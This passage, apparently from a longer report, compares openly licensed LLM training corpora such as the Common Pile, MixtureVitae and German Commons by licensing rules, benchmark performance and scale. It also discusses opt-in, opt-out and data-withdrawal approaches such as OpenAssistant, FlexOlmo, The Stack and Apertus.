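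| MixtureVitae | 211 billion tokens | Openly licensed text, government websites and synthetic text | Three tiers of legal risk, assigned by type of source |
| German Commons | 155 billion tokens | Public domain and openly licensed German text | A standard licence tag on every document, taken on trust from the provider |

The sizes are less comparable than they look. *MixtureVitae* (Nguyen, May and colleagues, 2025) puts KL3M at about 580 billion tokens, while *The German Commons* (Gienapp, Schlatt and colleagues, 2025) gives 1.35 trillion. Some builders count tokens before cleaning and others after. Adding the rows together would also count some text more than once, because some corpora include parts of others. MixtureVitae takes news and law from the Open License Corpus, and the German Commons started from the German part of Common Corpus.

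Gienapp and colleagues kept 70 billion of the 112 billion German tokens in Common Corpus after applying stricter criteria for licences and text quality, which gives some idea of how much a training set's size depends on its admission rules.

KL3M has the most cautious rule on licences. It leaves out share-alike text, which avoids the question of whether a model trained on Wikipedia must carry Wikipedia's licence but also excludes Wikipedia from the training data. The German Commons accepts share-alike text and tags each document with its licence, which is the closest any of these projects comes to the licence file in a software repository. Its weakness is that Gienapp and colleagues did not audit the tags. They relied on libraries, universities and public agencies to label documents correctly, and they say some labels may be wrong as a result.

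### What the Common Pile lets in

The Common Pile has the best-documented rules. Kandpal and colleagues drew on 30 sources, including research papers, source code, patents, court decisions, old books, wikis and video transcripts. They accepted a work if it was in the public domain or if its licence met the Open Knowledge Foundation's Open Definition, which requires that anyone may use, change and share the work for any purpose. This excludes Creative Commons licences that forbid commercial use or adaptations. For software, they accepted the permissive licences approved by the Blue Oak Council. These rules admit Wikipedia's article on the Gregorian calendar but exclude the GPL-licensed file leap.c.

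Kandpal and colleagues also wanted the licence information to come from the copyright holder. This ruled out three sources that other projects have used: OpenAlex, a catalogue of research papers with unreliable licence data; YouTube Commons, a set of transcripts from videos marked CC BY; and a copy of the Hacker News discussion site on Kaggle, a data-sharing platform. YouTube lets uploaders pick a CC BY licence, and people apply it to films they don't own. The team instead hand-picked more than 2,000 channels that publish original material and transcribed 1.1 million of their videos. They also collected about 330,000 small wikis and removed those made up of song lyrics or transcripts, since the volunteers who typed them had no right to license them.

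YouTube Commons supplies about 9% of the German Commons, or 14 billion tokens, and is also part of MixtureVitae. Two corpora can therefore both be described as openly licensed even though one contains material that was excluded from the other as untrustworthy.

### Why a collection licence is not enough

Many web corpora are released under ODC-By, a licence that requires users to give credit. Dolma, FineWeb and TxT360, three large corpora for training language models, all use it. The licence covers each dataset as a compilation, but not the documents in it.

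Suppose a woman writes a blog about repairing clocks and reserves all her rights. A crawler copies her posts, and they end up in FineWeb, whose builders publish the whole corpus under ODC-By. The builders can license their own work of selecting and arranging the pages, but not her posts, because she never gave them permission. A developer who sees "ODC-By" on the dataset's page and concludes that the text is openly licensed makes the same mistake as a publisher who gets permission from an anthology's editor but not from its poets.

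This is why Kandpal and colleagues couldn't simply take an existing web corpus with an open label and had to find the openly licensed pages themselves.

### Checking 1,000 websites by hand

The Common Pile v0.1 searched 52 snapshots of Common Crawl, about half of those available, for pages containing a CC BY, CC BY-SA or CC0 marker. Many matches were false. For example, a page might credit one CC BY photograph but reserve all rights in the article around it. The paper therefore checked the 1,000 domains with the most text and kept the 537 where the Creative Commons licence covered all of it.

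Automatic searches also miss some openly licensed pages, for example when a site shows its licence as an image. Some authors write terms that no program can interpret. Kandpal and colleagues mention "MIT-ish terms" and pages that combine "All rights reserved" with CC BY.

The failure rate of almost half among the largest sites suggests that keywords are unreliable, and MixtureVitae partly relies on them. Nguyen and colleagues checked a list of about 50 permissively licensed domains by hand, but then added pages from elsewhere that contained phrases such as "CC-BY-SA" and no phrase such as "all rights reserved". Excluding pages that reserve all rights removes some of the false matches. It wouldn't remove an article whose author credits a CC BY-SA photograph and states no license for the text, which copyright protects by default.

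### What an open licence still leaves out

The Common Pile includes comments as well as code. Under GitHub's terms of service, the issues and discussions attached to a project inherit the project's licence, and Kandpal and colleagues collected them from about ten million repositories. Someone who reported a bug in an MIT-licensed project in 2015 has therefore licensed the report to everyone, probably without thinking of it as a work, whereas the volunteer who released the date library chose a licence herself.

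Users of Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, license their posts under CC BY-SA, and the company used to publish regular copies of everything. In July 2024 it stopped posting them to the Internet Archive and made users log in and download each site separately. The new files left out many questions. Kandpal and colleagues combined the last official copies with ones that volunteers had uploaded. The licence allows this whatever the company prefers, much as free software licences protect users when a project's owner no longer wants to share it.

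Even the Common Pile doesn't carry authors' notices into training. Its cleaning step deletes repetitive text, and Kandpal and colleagues list licence statements among the examples. They point out that giving credit is fairly easy when redistributing a dataset, but tracing a model's output back to the documents that influenced it is still a research problem. They also froze their licence information in late 2024, so it misses later changes to authors' terms.

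### From eight terabytes to a training mix

Kandpal and colleagues filtered out most of the Common Pile before training models on it. Of its 7.6 terabytes, 4.8 are source code, and they kept only the well-documented code in 15 programming and markup languages, which came to 260 gigabytes. They also removed duplicates, most non-English text, badly scanned books and toxic passages. This left 1.84 terabytes. Their figures work out to about four bytes per token, so that is roughly 460 billion tokens.

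To decide how much of each source to use, they trained a small model on each of the larger sources and found that a source's size was a poor guide to its quality. Patents make up 36% of the filtered text, but patent language is repetitive and unlike ordinary writing. The final mix, called the Comma dataset, uses a quarter of the patents once and most of the better sources six times.

About half of the filtered text, by size, is in the public domain, mainly patents, court decisions, government documents and old books, but that share drops to about a tenth in the Comma mix. The other nine-tenths come from people who chose an open licence or posted on a site that applied one, mostly scientists, programmers, and contributors to Stack Exchange and Wikipedia. Because the model learns mostly from living authors, a developer can't use the old books in the corpus to avoid the question of whether an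 open licence amounts to consent.

### How the Comma models compare

Kandpal and colleagues first ran a small controlled experiment. They trained identical models with 1.7 billion weights on 28 billion tokens from each of several corpora, then averaged each model's scores on seven multiple-choice tests.

| Training data | Mean score (%) |
|---|---|
| FineWeb (unlicensed web text) | 43.7 |
| OSCAR (unlicensed web text) | 40.9 |
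| Comma dataset | 40.8 |
| The Pile (mixed sources) | 39.6 |
| Common Corpus | 37.6 |
| Open License Corpus | 37.3 |
| KL3M | 36.2 |

The Comma dataset beat the other openly licensed corpora on every test. It matched FineWeb on ARC, a set of school science questions. On MMLU, which consists of exam questions from dozens of subjects, Comma got 29.5% and FineWeb 29.1%, but this result means little because both scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

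The losses are clearer. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene, Comma got 39.9% and FineWeb 48.2%. Comma was also well behind on PIQA, which covers practical household tasks. Kandpal and colleagues cite research that links HellaSwag scores to personal blogs, tutorials, and writing about hobbies and sports, all of which people rarely release under open licences.

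They then trained two seven-billion-parameter models, one on one trillion tokens and the other on two trillion, and compared them with well-known models of the same size and training budget. The comparison models trained on unlicensed text included Meta's first Llama and MPT at one trillion tokens, and Llama 2 and a DeepSeek model at two trillion. Each row of the table gives the best score among the comparison models, so the model behind that score changes from row to row. Qwen3 8B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, was trained on 36 trillion tokens.

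| Test | Comma, 1 trillion | Best rival, 1 trillion | Comma, 2 trillion | Best rival, 2 trillion | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, harder set | 52.8 | 50.8 | 45.8 | 49.5 | 57.2 |
| ARC, easier set | 68.4 | 70.5 | 71.8 | 69.5 | 74.5 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 42.4 | 45.2 | 49.8 | 48.5 | 77.0 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 75.7 | 75.4 | 78.6 | 80.2 | 86.1 |
| HellaSwag (everyday scenes) | 62.6 | 77.6 | 64.4 | 76.2 | 77.0 |
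| OpenBookQA (basic science) | 47.0 | 51.2 | 46.2 | 52.0 | 50.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 59.4 | 63.3 | 64.0 | 66.6 | 66.4 |
| PIQA (practical tasks) | 70.8 | 78.0 | 72.5 | 77.9 | 78.2 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 50.8 | 50.3 | 52.3 | 51.6 | 55.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 36.5 | 27.6 | 44.2 | 43.1 | 94.5 |
| MBPP (programming) | 35.5 | 33.9 | 41.5 | 43.8 | 67.5 |
| Mean | 54.7 | 54.5 | 57.4 | 58.8 | 71.3 |

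Comma's mean score is level with its rivals'. The one-trillion-token model has the top score on five of the eleven tests and the lowest on three (HellaSwag, OpenBookQA and PIQA). Kandpal and colleagues write that it wins on more than half, which is true against the three rivals in their main chart, but a fourth, StableLM, beats it on MMLU. The two-trillion-token model has the top score on four tests and the lowest on the same three.

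Comma does best at programming, probably because programmers have released so much code under open licences. In these tests, a problem counts as solved if any of ten attempts works.

These are fair comparisons of budget, but the rivals date from 2023 and 2024 and their developers used different methods and mixes. A tie between Comma and Llama 2 therefore doesn't prove that the licence restriction did no harm to performance, because Comma's builders may simply have had better recipes by 2025. Small changes to the recipe made little difference, as two further one-trillion-token runs with a different batch size and order of training data got almost the same mean.

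### A controlled comparison with 300 billion tokens

Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *open-sci-ref-0.02*, removed the difference in recipes by training the same 1.7-billion-parameter model with the same settings separately on nine corpora, using 300 billion tokens of each. They averaged the results of eleven tests. They classified three of the nine corpora as permissive. Their main unlicensed reference in this comparison was FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages.

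| Score (out of 1) | FineWeb-Edu | MixtureVitae | Comma dataset | Common Corpus, English part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 11 tests | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| MMLU | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.21 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| HellaSwag | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Mean of 9 tests, without MMLU and CommonsenseQA | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.53 |

Comma and Common Corpus came last of the nine, behind even the Pile (0.54), which Comma had beaten in the earlier test by Kandpal and colleagues. In that test, Kandpal and colleagues raised one training setting, weight decay, because a higher value worked slightly better, perhaps because of the repeated text. Nezhurina and colleagues tuned their recipe on two web corpora, one of them FineWeb-Edu, and applied it unchanged to everything else, though they acknowledge that it may suit those two corpora better. Their models also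 trained on more than ten times as much text. I put more weight on the later result because Comma has to compete with web corpora, and a tuning advantage of a few points probably wouldn't close a gap of 0.07.

The result is also limited to a particular kind of test, since none of the eleven measures programming or mathematics. Nguyen and colleagues ran separate tests that do, using the same training recipe. On MBPP, the model trained on Comma solved 22% of the problems, while one trained on a trillion tokens of FineWeb-Edu solved none. This gap is unsurprising because FineWeb-Edu is a web corpus, and a real developer would add code to it. But a fifth of Comma's mix is code and discussion of code, and the eleven-test mean leaves out the programming ability that the model gains from it.

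### How MixtureVitae closes the gap

MixtureVitae almost matches FineWeb-Edu, so it is the best evidence that training data can be both permitted and effective. It closes nearly all of the gap on two tests, MMLU and CommonsenseQA, where it is far ahead. On the other nine tests, FineWeb-Edu leads by 0.64 to 0.59. If CommonsenseQA alone is left out, MixtureVitae falls from fourth place to seventh.

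Nguyen and colleagues had reported that MixtureVitae surpasses FineWeb-Edu at this size. They used ten of the eleven tests, omitting CommonsenseQA. On those ten, FineWeb-Edu leads by about 0.60 to 0.57 in the later scores from Nezhurina and colleagues. The later paper adjusts five of the tests for answer length, which may explain the reversal. Several people worked on both papers, so they had no obvious motive to mark MixtureVitae down.

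MixtureVitae's rank among the nine corpora also rose with model size, from eighth at 0.13 billion parameters to fourth at 1.7 billion. These results don't show whether it would keep rising at the sizes people use.

The corpus differs from others in its large share of worked problems, instructions and answers, many of which language models wrote. Nguyen and colleagues tested the effect of this material by training on 100 billion tokens with parts of the corpus removed. Without the instruction, reasoning and maths material, the score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 0.47 to 0.03. Removing the web pages instead lowered it only to 0.41. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of synthetic text, because people wrote some of the instruction data.

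Training on text that resembles a test can raise a model's score without making it more capable. Nguyen and colleagues searched their corpus for test questions by looking for shared runs of 13 words. They found enough overlap with MBPP to remove 169 of its 500 problems, but the model's score on the rest stayed at 0.38, so it hadn't simply memorised the answers. The search can't detect problems reworded with new names and numbers, though. A corpus full of school maths problems will also help with a test made of school maths problems, which may not bother people who want a model that does maths.

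### Who wrote the synthetic text

Kandpal and colleagues excluded all text generated by language models. They considered it unsettled whether anyone can openly license the output of a model that learned from unlicensed work. Nguyen and colleagues accept such text only if the material that prompted it is permissively licensed or in the public domain, and the model that generated it has a permissive licence such as Apache.

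The datasets are named, but the models that generated them aren't listed. One dataset is called Magpie-Phi3-Pro, evidently after Phi-3, an open-weight model from Microsoft. Other parts of the training data are rewritten versions of web pages.

The condition on the model's licence doesn't achieve much, because a developer can train a model on any text and still release it under Apache. Suppose a company trains a model on a web corpus that includes the clock repairer's blog and releases it under Apache, and somebody uses the model to write 50,000 maths exercises. The exercises can go into MixtureVitae even though the clock repairer never licensed anything, although the chance that a given exercise contains her expression is tiny.

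Whether this is a problem depends on why someone wants a licensed corpus. A company worried about being sued is probably safer with synthetic exercises than with copied web pages, since the exercises rarely reproduce anyone's text. For a person who objects to training without consent, MixtureVitae has moved that training to an earlier stage. It shows that a developer can come close to FineWeb-Edu without copying much unlicensed text itself, while relying on other developers who may have copied a great deal.

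In principle, a model trained only on licensed text could write the exercises, but it would need to be good at maths. The 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on Comma scored 6% on GSM8K, though a larger one might do better.

MixtureVitae is looser than the Common Pile about government websites as well as synthetic text. About 11 billion of its tokens come from government websites outside the US federal government, and those governments often hold copyright in their pages. Nguyen and colleagues justify including these pages under fair use and the EU's text and data mining exception. Their arguments are reasonable, since governments publish such pages for the public to read and don't sell them. But this part of the corpus doesn't rely on permission, and the researchers accurately call their approach "permissive-first".

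### How much openly licensed text there is

Comma's second model needed two trillion training tokens, but the filtered Common Pile has about 460 billion, so Kandpal and colleagues repeated data. The one-trillion-token model was trained on the smallest high-quality sources, such as open textbooks, about six times in the main phase and twice more in a short final phase. The two-trillion-token model doubled the repetitions in each phase, so it was trained on some documents about 16 times.

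Kandpal and colleagues cite research that found repeating good text can be better than adding bad text, though the benefit shrinks with more repetition. Doubling Comma's training to two trillion tokens raised its mean score from 54.7 to 57.4. Kandpal and colleagues ran the same mix twice, and they think a mix designed for two trillion tokens would have done better.

Qwen3 8B was trained on 36 trillion tokens. To match that, a developer would need 78 passes through the filtered Common Pile. The unfiltered version, including the code and scans that Kandpal and colleagues removed, has about 1.9 trillion tokens and would still require 19 passes. The 36 trillion tokens may also include repeated text, so the gap in distinct text could be smaller.

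The shortage is worst for ordinary web pages. After all the checks, the Common Pile had 58 gigabytes of openly licensed text from Common Crawl, or about 15 billion tokens. FineWeb-Edu, which is itself only a selection of web text, has about 1.3 trillion. Adding the other half of Common Crawl's snapshots wouldn't help much, because their pages are largely duplicates.

About half of the Common Pile, roughly 3.8 terabytes, dates from 2020 or later. That is about 190 billion tokens a year over five years, before filtering. At that rate, reaching 36 trillion tokens would take well over a century. A better search would find more text, and authors may openly license more of their work, but openly licensed human writing still seems unlikely to catch up with the largest training runs.

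Less open text is available in languages other than English, and it is often very old. News and culture make up 82% of the German Commons, and most of that is digitised newspapers and books whose copyright has expired. One newspaper archive covers 1671 to 1994. Scientific text makes up about 0.5%. A model trained on this corpus would learn from a lot of nineteenth-century German and little text about recent inventions.

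### Licence, subject matter and scale

Licensing requirements affect a model's performance only indirectly, by ruling out some documents and reducing the amount of text available for training.

Subject matter affects scores on HellaSwag. MPT, trained on one trillion tokens of unlicensed text, scored 77.6, about the same as Qwen3 8B, which had 36 times as much training. Comma, trained on as many tokens as MPT, scored 62.6. The second Comma model had more training and scored 64.4, which suggests that more training on the same sources is unlikely to close the gap. Comma needs writing about daily life, so persuading a few large hobby sites and blogging platforms to offer open licences might help more than adding another terabyte of patents.

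In programming, by contrast, Comma is ahead of its rivals on HumanEval at one trillion tokens and level with them at two, though all of them are far below Qwen3's 94.5. The licensing restriction did no harm here, and the gap with Qwen3 comes from the amount of training and two years of better methods. The same is true of the overall mean, where the best unlicensed rival at one trillion tokens trails Qwen3 by 16.8 points and Comma trails it by 16.6.

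Nezhurina and colleagues conclude that licensing status alone doesn't predict performance. Scores for their unlicensed corpora range from 0.54 for the Pile to 0.64 for Nemotron-CC-HQ, a filtered web corpus from NVIDIA that also contains synthetic text. That spread is wider than the gap between Comma and FineWeb-Edu, so curation evidently matters a lot. But all six unlicensed corpora scored higher than the two that contain only human-written, openly licensed text, so the restriction seems to lower scores at this size. None of these experiments measures the effect directly, which would require comparing a licensed and an unlicensed corpus with the same mix of subjects.

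The licence also limits scale indirectly. A developer who accepts the restriction runs out of fresh text at around half a trillion good tokens, while others can keep going. This hardly matters for small models, but it matters a great deal for a company that wants to compete with the leading open-weight models.

The stronger Comma model scored 14 points below Qwen3 8B on average, 27 below on MMLU and 50 below on HumanEval. Both models date from the first half of 2025. Comma's weights haven't changed since then, while other developers have released stronger open-weight models, so Comma must now trail the current leaders by more. Kandpal and colleagues knew of no earlier model of its size and budget trained on openly licensed text, and the controlled experiments with newer corpora used models of at most 1.7 billion parameters.

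A free software project that wants a coding assistant whose training data it can fully account for may accept that gap. Most companies won't, but they have an intermediate option, which Apertus, a family of open models from 2025, illustrates. Its developers used web text without an open licence but respected site owners' opt-outs. This gave them far more training data and a weaker claim to anyone's consent.

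## Opt-in, opt-out and withdrawal of data

An open-weight developer who wants clearer consent than an old licence provides can limit training to material that people contribute for that purpose (opt-in). Alternatively, the developer can collect public material and leave out whatever people object to (opt-out). The value of either approach depends on who gets the chance to respond, how much they know about the project, and what the developer can still do if people change their minds.

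### Corpora written by volunteers

OpenAssistant was a 2023 project to build an open counterpart to ChatGPT using conversations written by volunteers. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a website that split the work into small tasks. One person typed a question, another wrote the reply a good assistant would give, and others rated or ranked the replies. More than 13,500 volunteers took part, and the resulting dataset has 161,443 messages in 35 languages, about 5% of them machine-written.

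Open Assistant told its users that they were contributing to a public dataset, and it released the data under a permissive licence. It later released a second set of about 135,000 messages under Apache 2.0. Moderators could delete messages, which kept them out of later training exports but not out of the project's database. A volunteer who changed their mind could presumably have asked a moderator to delete their messages, but this would not have removed copies that other people had already downloaded.

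Mozilla's Common Voice project collects speech in a similar way. Volunteers read sentences aloud, and other volunteers check the recordings. According to *Common Voice* (2019), the project began with English in July 2017, opened to any language in June 2018 and uses permissive licensing. *Review of end-to-end speech synthesis technology based on deep learning* (2021) reports 9,283 hours of speech in 60 languages, and *Efficient Compression of Multitask Multilingual Speech Models* (2024) reports 110 languages in version 13. Speech raises an extra problem, because a voice can identify the speaker. The speakers agreed to take part, but many of the sentences they read come from Wikipedia, whose editors had agreed only to an open licence.

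Aya, a multilingual project run by the research arm of the company Cohere, looks far bigger because its collection has 513 million examples of instructions and answers (*Aya Model*, 2024). That number is a poor measure of how much text people wrote for the project. The collection, which Singh, Vargus and colleagues introduced in *Aya Dataset* (2024), combines contributors' writing with translations and data made from templates. Contributors wrote templates in 74 languages, and a single template can turn every entry in an existing dataset into an instruction.

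These corpora are tiny by pre-training standards. OpenAssistant's second release is about 167 megabytes, including ratings and other labels. At four bytes per token, that is roughly 42 million tokens. The larger Comma model, trained on the Common Pile, processed two trillion tokens, nearly 48,000 times as many. Common Voice's 9,283 hours are little more than 1% of the audio that OpenAI reported using for Whisper.

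Volunteers can therefore supply text for the shorter phase after pre-training, but pre-training itself requires other people's text. For example, the European Open Source AI Index lists an OpenAssistant model built on Pythia-12B, whose developers had trained it on the Pile. The volunteers had agreed to the use of their text in the last stage of training, but OpenAssistant had no such agreement with the people whose writing was in the Pile.

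Under its *Terms and Privacy*, Public AI adds users' conversations to a shared "Data Flywheel" only if they explicitly opt in. It may use all users' conversations to improve its own service, whether or not they opt in.

### Training a module without handing over the data

A publisher or hospital may be willing to help train a model but not to give away its archive. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, propose a method for this. Their model is a mixture of experts, which means that each of its layers contains several interchangeable modules and a router that chooses among them for every token. The method works like this:

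1. The researchers train a public model with seven billion weights on a trillion tokens of web text.
2. Each data owner downloads it, copies its modules and trains the copies on the owner's private text, for about 50 billion tokens. The rest of the model stays frozen, so the new modules learn to work alongside the public ones.
3. The owner also trains a router entry, a list of numbers that represents the kind of text its modules suit.
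4. The owner sends back the modules and the router entry, and keeps the text.
5. The researchers stack the entries into one router. They lower each private module's score slightly, because it has only ever competed with the public module and now has to compete with other owners' modules too.

When the model runs, the router scores every module for the current token and keeps the highest-scoring ones. It then combines their outputs in proportions that depend on the scores:

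output = p₁ × (output of module 1) + p₂ × (output of module 2) + …

Suppose the router keeps the two highest-scoring modules, and a token from a news story scores 2 for the news module, 1 for the public module and −1 for the code module. The usual formula (softmax) gives the news module 73% of the weight and the public module 27%. If the newspaper withdraws, the model's operator deletes the news modules and their router entry. The public module then gets 88% and the code module 12%, without any retraining.

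Because the other owners never trained on the newspaper's text, deleting its modules removes practically all of its influence. A faint trace may remain if the researchers tune the router on public documents chosen because they resemble each owner's data.

Shi and colleagues tested the method with seven datasets that stood in for private ones, including news, maths, code and Reddit posts. The finished model has 37 billion weights and uses 20 billion at a time. The table compares some of its scores with those of the strongest earlier merging method they tried, which averages the predictions of separately trained models.

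| Tests | Public model | Earlier merging method | FlexOlmo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 11 groups of tests | 42.4 | 47.6 | 52.4 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 55.9 | 59.4 | 60.4 |
| Maths | 8.2 | 23.1 | 48.5 |
| Programming | 1.1 | 24.0 | 17.2 |
| News writing | 76.0 | 73.6 | 80.7 |

The FlexOlmo paper reports an average gain of 41% over the public model, but the means in its table rise by only about 24%, so it must calculate the average differently. Maths and programming account for about half of the rise. In a smaller test with four datasets, FlexOlmo scored 47.8. An ordinary mixture of experts trained on all the data together scored 46.3 with the same amount of computation and 51.5 with twice as much, so keeping the data apart is a moderate disadvantage.

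Removing the news modules lowered the scores for news writing and left unrelated tests largely unchanged. The researchers also tested whether outsiders could extract an owner's text from its modules, by giving the model the openings of 10,000 documents from the maths data and letting it continue each one ten times. FlexOlmo closely reproduced 0.7% of the documents, compared with 0.1% for a model that had never seen them. Shi and colleagues think some owners will accept that risk, and recommend training with formal privacy guarantees if the data are sensitive.

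The experiment shows that the technique works, but the "private" datasets were ones the researchers already had, so it is weaker evidence about whether real owners would join. The method also suits institutions better than individuals. Even the smallest dataset, which the researchers trained on three times, must have had around 17 billion tokens, while the date library has a few thousand. The public model was trained on Common Crawl, so people whose web pages were used had no module to withdraw.

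### Removal requests at The Stack

BigCode, the project behind the StarCoder models, filtered its corpus by licence and then let individual programmers opt out. For *The Stack*, Kocetkov, Li and colleagues (2022) downloaded 137 million GitHub repositories, and their software found no licence in more than 80% of them. They kept only permissively licensed files, about 10% of the code by size, and left out GPL code because copyleft supporters had objected strongly to training on it.

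The filter accepted a file if at least one repository containing it had a permissive licence. The corpus could therefore have included leap.c if somebody had wrongly copied it into an MIT-licensed project. The team also mistook some weaker copyleft licences, such as the LGPL, for permissive ones and later removed that code.

Hughes and colleagues write that BigCode kept only code under licences without an attribution clause. That can't be literally true, because most of the permissively licensed repositories used MIT or Apache 2.0, and both require people to keep notices. BigCode did release a search tool that lets users check whether generated code matches something in The Stack, find the source of the match and follow its licence.

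In November 2022 the project launched "Am I in The Stack", which lets programmers look up whether the corpus contains their repositories. To opt out, programmers at first had to fill in a form and then open an issue in a private repository to prove they owned the GitHub account. Staff checked each request by hand and removed all of the person's public repositories at once. By the time StarCoder came out, the lookup tool had a link that let programmers send the request in two clicks.

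| Cut-off for requests | Who had asked | What BigCode removed |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2022 | 9 people | 138 repositories |
| 9 February 2023 | 44 people | Their repositories |
| 20 November 2023 | 91 users and organisations | 1,561 repositories, or 22,066 files |

The first row comes from *SantaCoder* (2023), which introduced BigCode's first model. The nine people had 299 repositories between them, but 161 of these were never in the corpus because they had no permissive licence. The last row comes from *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024). The second version of the corpus has about 900 billion tokens and draws mainly on the Software Heritage archive, according to *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of code models.

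In 2022 Kocetkov and colleagues found nearly 17 million repositories under MIT or Apache 2.0 alone, so 1,561 removals made almost no difference to what a model could learn. BigCode could therefore have been more generous, for example by emailing the addresses in the version control logs, as VLC and OpenSSL did, although at this scale many messages would have bounced and others would have looked like spam.

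### Crawler refusals and Apertus

Websites usually refuse crawlers through robots.txt, a text file that names crawlers and the pages they should avoid, but nothing forces crawlers to obey it. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Consent in Crisis*, surveyed the growth of websites' restrictions on AI developers. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, report that by April 2024 refusals covered 5–7% of the tokens in three well-known web corpora. In January 2025 Fan and colleagues measured 8% in FineWeb-Edu. The corpora differ, so part of that increase may not be real, and the later figure is now almost two years old.

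Developers who respect these files usually check them only when they crawl. If the clock repairer blocked AI crawlers in 2024, a page that Common Crawl had copied in 2016 would remain in the archive, and anyone who trained on the archive would use it. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, applied refusals to the past as well. The Apertus models come from Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre, and have up to 70 billion weights. Their developers did the following:

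1. They ranked websites by how much text each contributed to two large web corpora, and took the top million for English and the top million for other languages.
2. They fetched each site's robots.txt file as it stood in January 2025.
3. If the file blocked any of eleven AI crawlers, or all crawlers, they removed the site's text from every crawl between 2013 and 2024.
4. If they found no file, they treated the text as usable.

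This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the multilingual ones. The third step matters most, because site owners can only block by name the crawlers they have heard of. Of the removed English documents, 82% came from sites that had blocked OpenAI's crawler and 6% from sites that had blocked the Allen Institute's. A small developer that looked only for its own crawler's name would therefore miss most refusals.

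The rule is weaker in other cases. If the clock repairer's blog has since gone offline, it has no robots.txt file, so its old pages stay in. The ranking also leaves out small sites, and the company that hosts a blog may control the file. Still, a refusal in January 2025 affected text collected twelve years earlier, and few developers apply refusals retroactively.

### What it costs to honour refusals

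Fan and colleagues, several of whom also worked on Apertus, measured how excluding sites that refused affects performance. They trained two models with 1.5 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, one from the full FineWeb-Edu corpus and one from a version without those sites. On ten general tests, the first averaged 42.5% and the second 42.8%, a difference small enough to be noise. When they also removed 1,158 news publishers, to simulate all of them refusing, the average was 42.6%.

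The researchers did find losses on narrower tests. The model trained without the refusing sites did worse on facts from tables and lists, and on false statements written to fool language models. They also found a loss in medicine. They took a model trained on 1.6 trillion permitted tokens and trained it on another 100 billion, with and without text from medical sites that had refused. Adding that text raised its score on a test of biomedical research questions from 61.4 to 63.0. With less training beforehand, the medical text made no consistent difference, so the loss from excluding it may grow as models get better.

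The experiment may understate how much refusals would hurt a large company. Both models trained on 100 billion tokens from a corpus of more than four trillion, so neither ran short of text. The experiment therefore measures only the effect of changing the mix of sources, while a developer that already uses all the text it can find would also lose volume. Fan and colleagues also say they don't know whether the result holds for larger models.

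Opting out doesn't keep all of a publisher's material out of a training corpus. *The New York Times* had blocked AI crawlers, but 0.27% of the documents in the filtered corpus still shared a run of 50 tokens with one of its articles, compared with 0.35% before filtering. Much of the overlap came from other sites that had republished the text. Fan and colleagues think republication helps explain why removing the news made so little difference to model performance. BigCode had the same problem with code that people had copied into other repositories.

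Honoring robots.txt still reduces performance far less than using only openly licensed text, which left Comma well behind FineWeb-Edu in the controlled comparison. A developer therefore can't easily argue that it had to ignore robots.txt.

### How the routes compare with a sign-off

A contributor who signs off under the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO) accepts stated terms, certifies that they have the right to submit the work, and leaves their name on a permanent public record.

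OpenAssistant comes closest to opt-in consent, because its volunteers wrote their messages for a dataset they knew would be public. According to its privacy policy, quoted by the terms-of-service review site ToS;DR in *This service gives your personal data to third parties*, LAION, which ran the service, stored each response sent through its Discord bot with the contributor's Discord ID. That record was private, so only LAION could find everything one person had written. It is less certain that contributors had the right to submit all of their text. Kilcher and colleagues tried to keep out text copied from elsewhere, but thought that some users might have entered data automatically.

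FlexOlmo keeps each data owner's contribution in a separate module of the model, which gives a better record of who contributed what than most datasets have. But only the owner sees the data, so outsiders would depend heavily on a certificate that the owner has the rights to use it, and the method doesn't provide one. A newspaper could train a module on articles by freelancers who had sold it only the right to print them, and Reddit could train one on its users' posts.

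BigCode reproduces only the record of where code came from. Its dataset, The Stack, includes this information for each file, but no programmer certified anything to BigCode, and software identified the licences. To have a repository removed, someone has to show that they control a GitHub account, which is easier to check than who owns the copyright.

For web text, Apertus relies on robots.txt files, which identify no author and contain no licence, and it treats a missing file as permission. It therefore counts silence as consent to training, whereas OpenSSL developers argued over whether silence could count as consent to a new open source licence. Hernández-Cano and colleagues published their filtering code, so outsiders can at least check how they applied the rule.

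All four routes give people some chance to decide about AI training, which a DCO sign-off doesn't. The DCO has no procedure for withdrawal, and the open source licence that contributors submit under is normally permanent. By accepting removal requests, BigCode gives programmers more ability to withdraw their code than free software projects usually do.

### Withdrawal after release

OpenSSL could delete objectors' code and release a new version. The project couldn't recall old copies either, and those still contained the deleted code. But users of an encryption library want the latest version for security reasons, so the old code falls out of use over time.

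Removing data from a trained model is much harder. Suppose the company in the sales example learns it had no right to use the figures for March. It can't subtract March from "sales = 50 × advertising + 7,500", because each adjustment to the two numbers built on the earlier ones, so March affected every later step. The company has to fit the formula again without March, which takes a second. Apertus's developers used up to 4,096 processors for their largest training runs, and wouldn't repeat one to meet a request to remove a blog.

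Researchers are working on machine unlearning, which tries to remove the effect of particular data from a model without retraining it. In 2023, Hughes and colleagues described removing specific information from trained weights as an open technical challenge, and in 2025, Shi and colleagues still described developers' ability to do it as limited. A company that runs its own model can also block outputs that match a protected text. An open-weight developer can include such a filter, but people who run the model on their own computers can switch it off.

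Developers can make a model less likely to recite its training data by changing how they train it. Apertus's developers used a method called Goldfish loss, which leaves about one token in fifty out of the calculation of the model's error. Because the model never learns to predict those tokens, it tends to make mistakes when reciting a passage. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that this largely prevented word-for-word recall, even of passages that appeared 128 times in training. The method helps authors who are worried about copying but not those who object to the training itself, because the model has still learned from their text.

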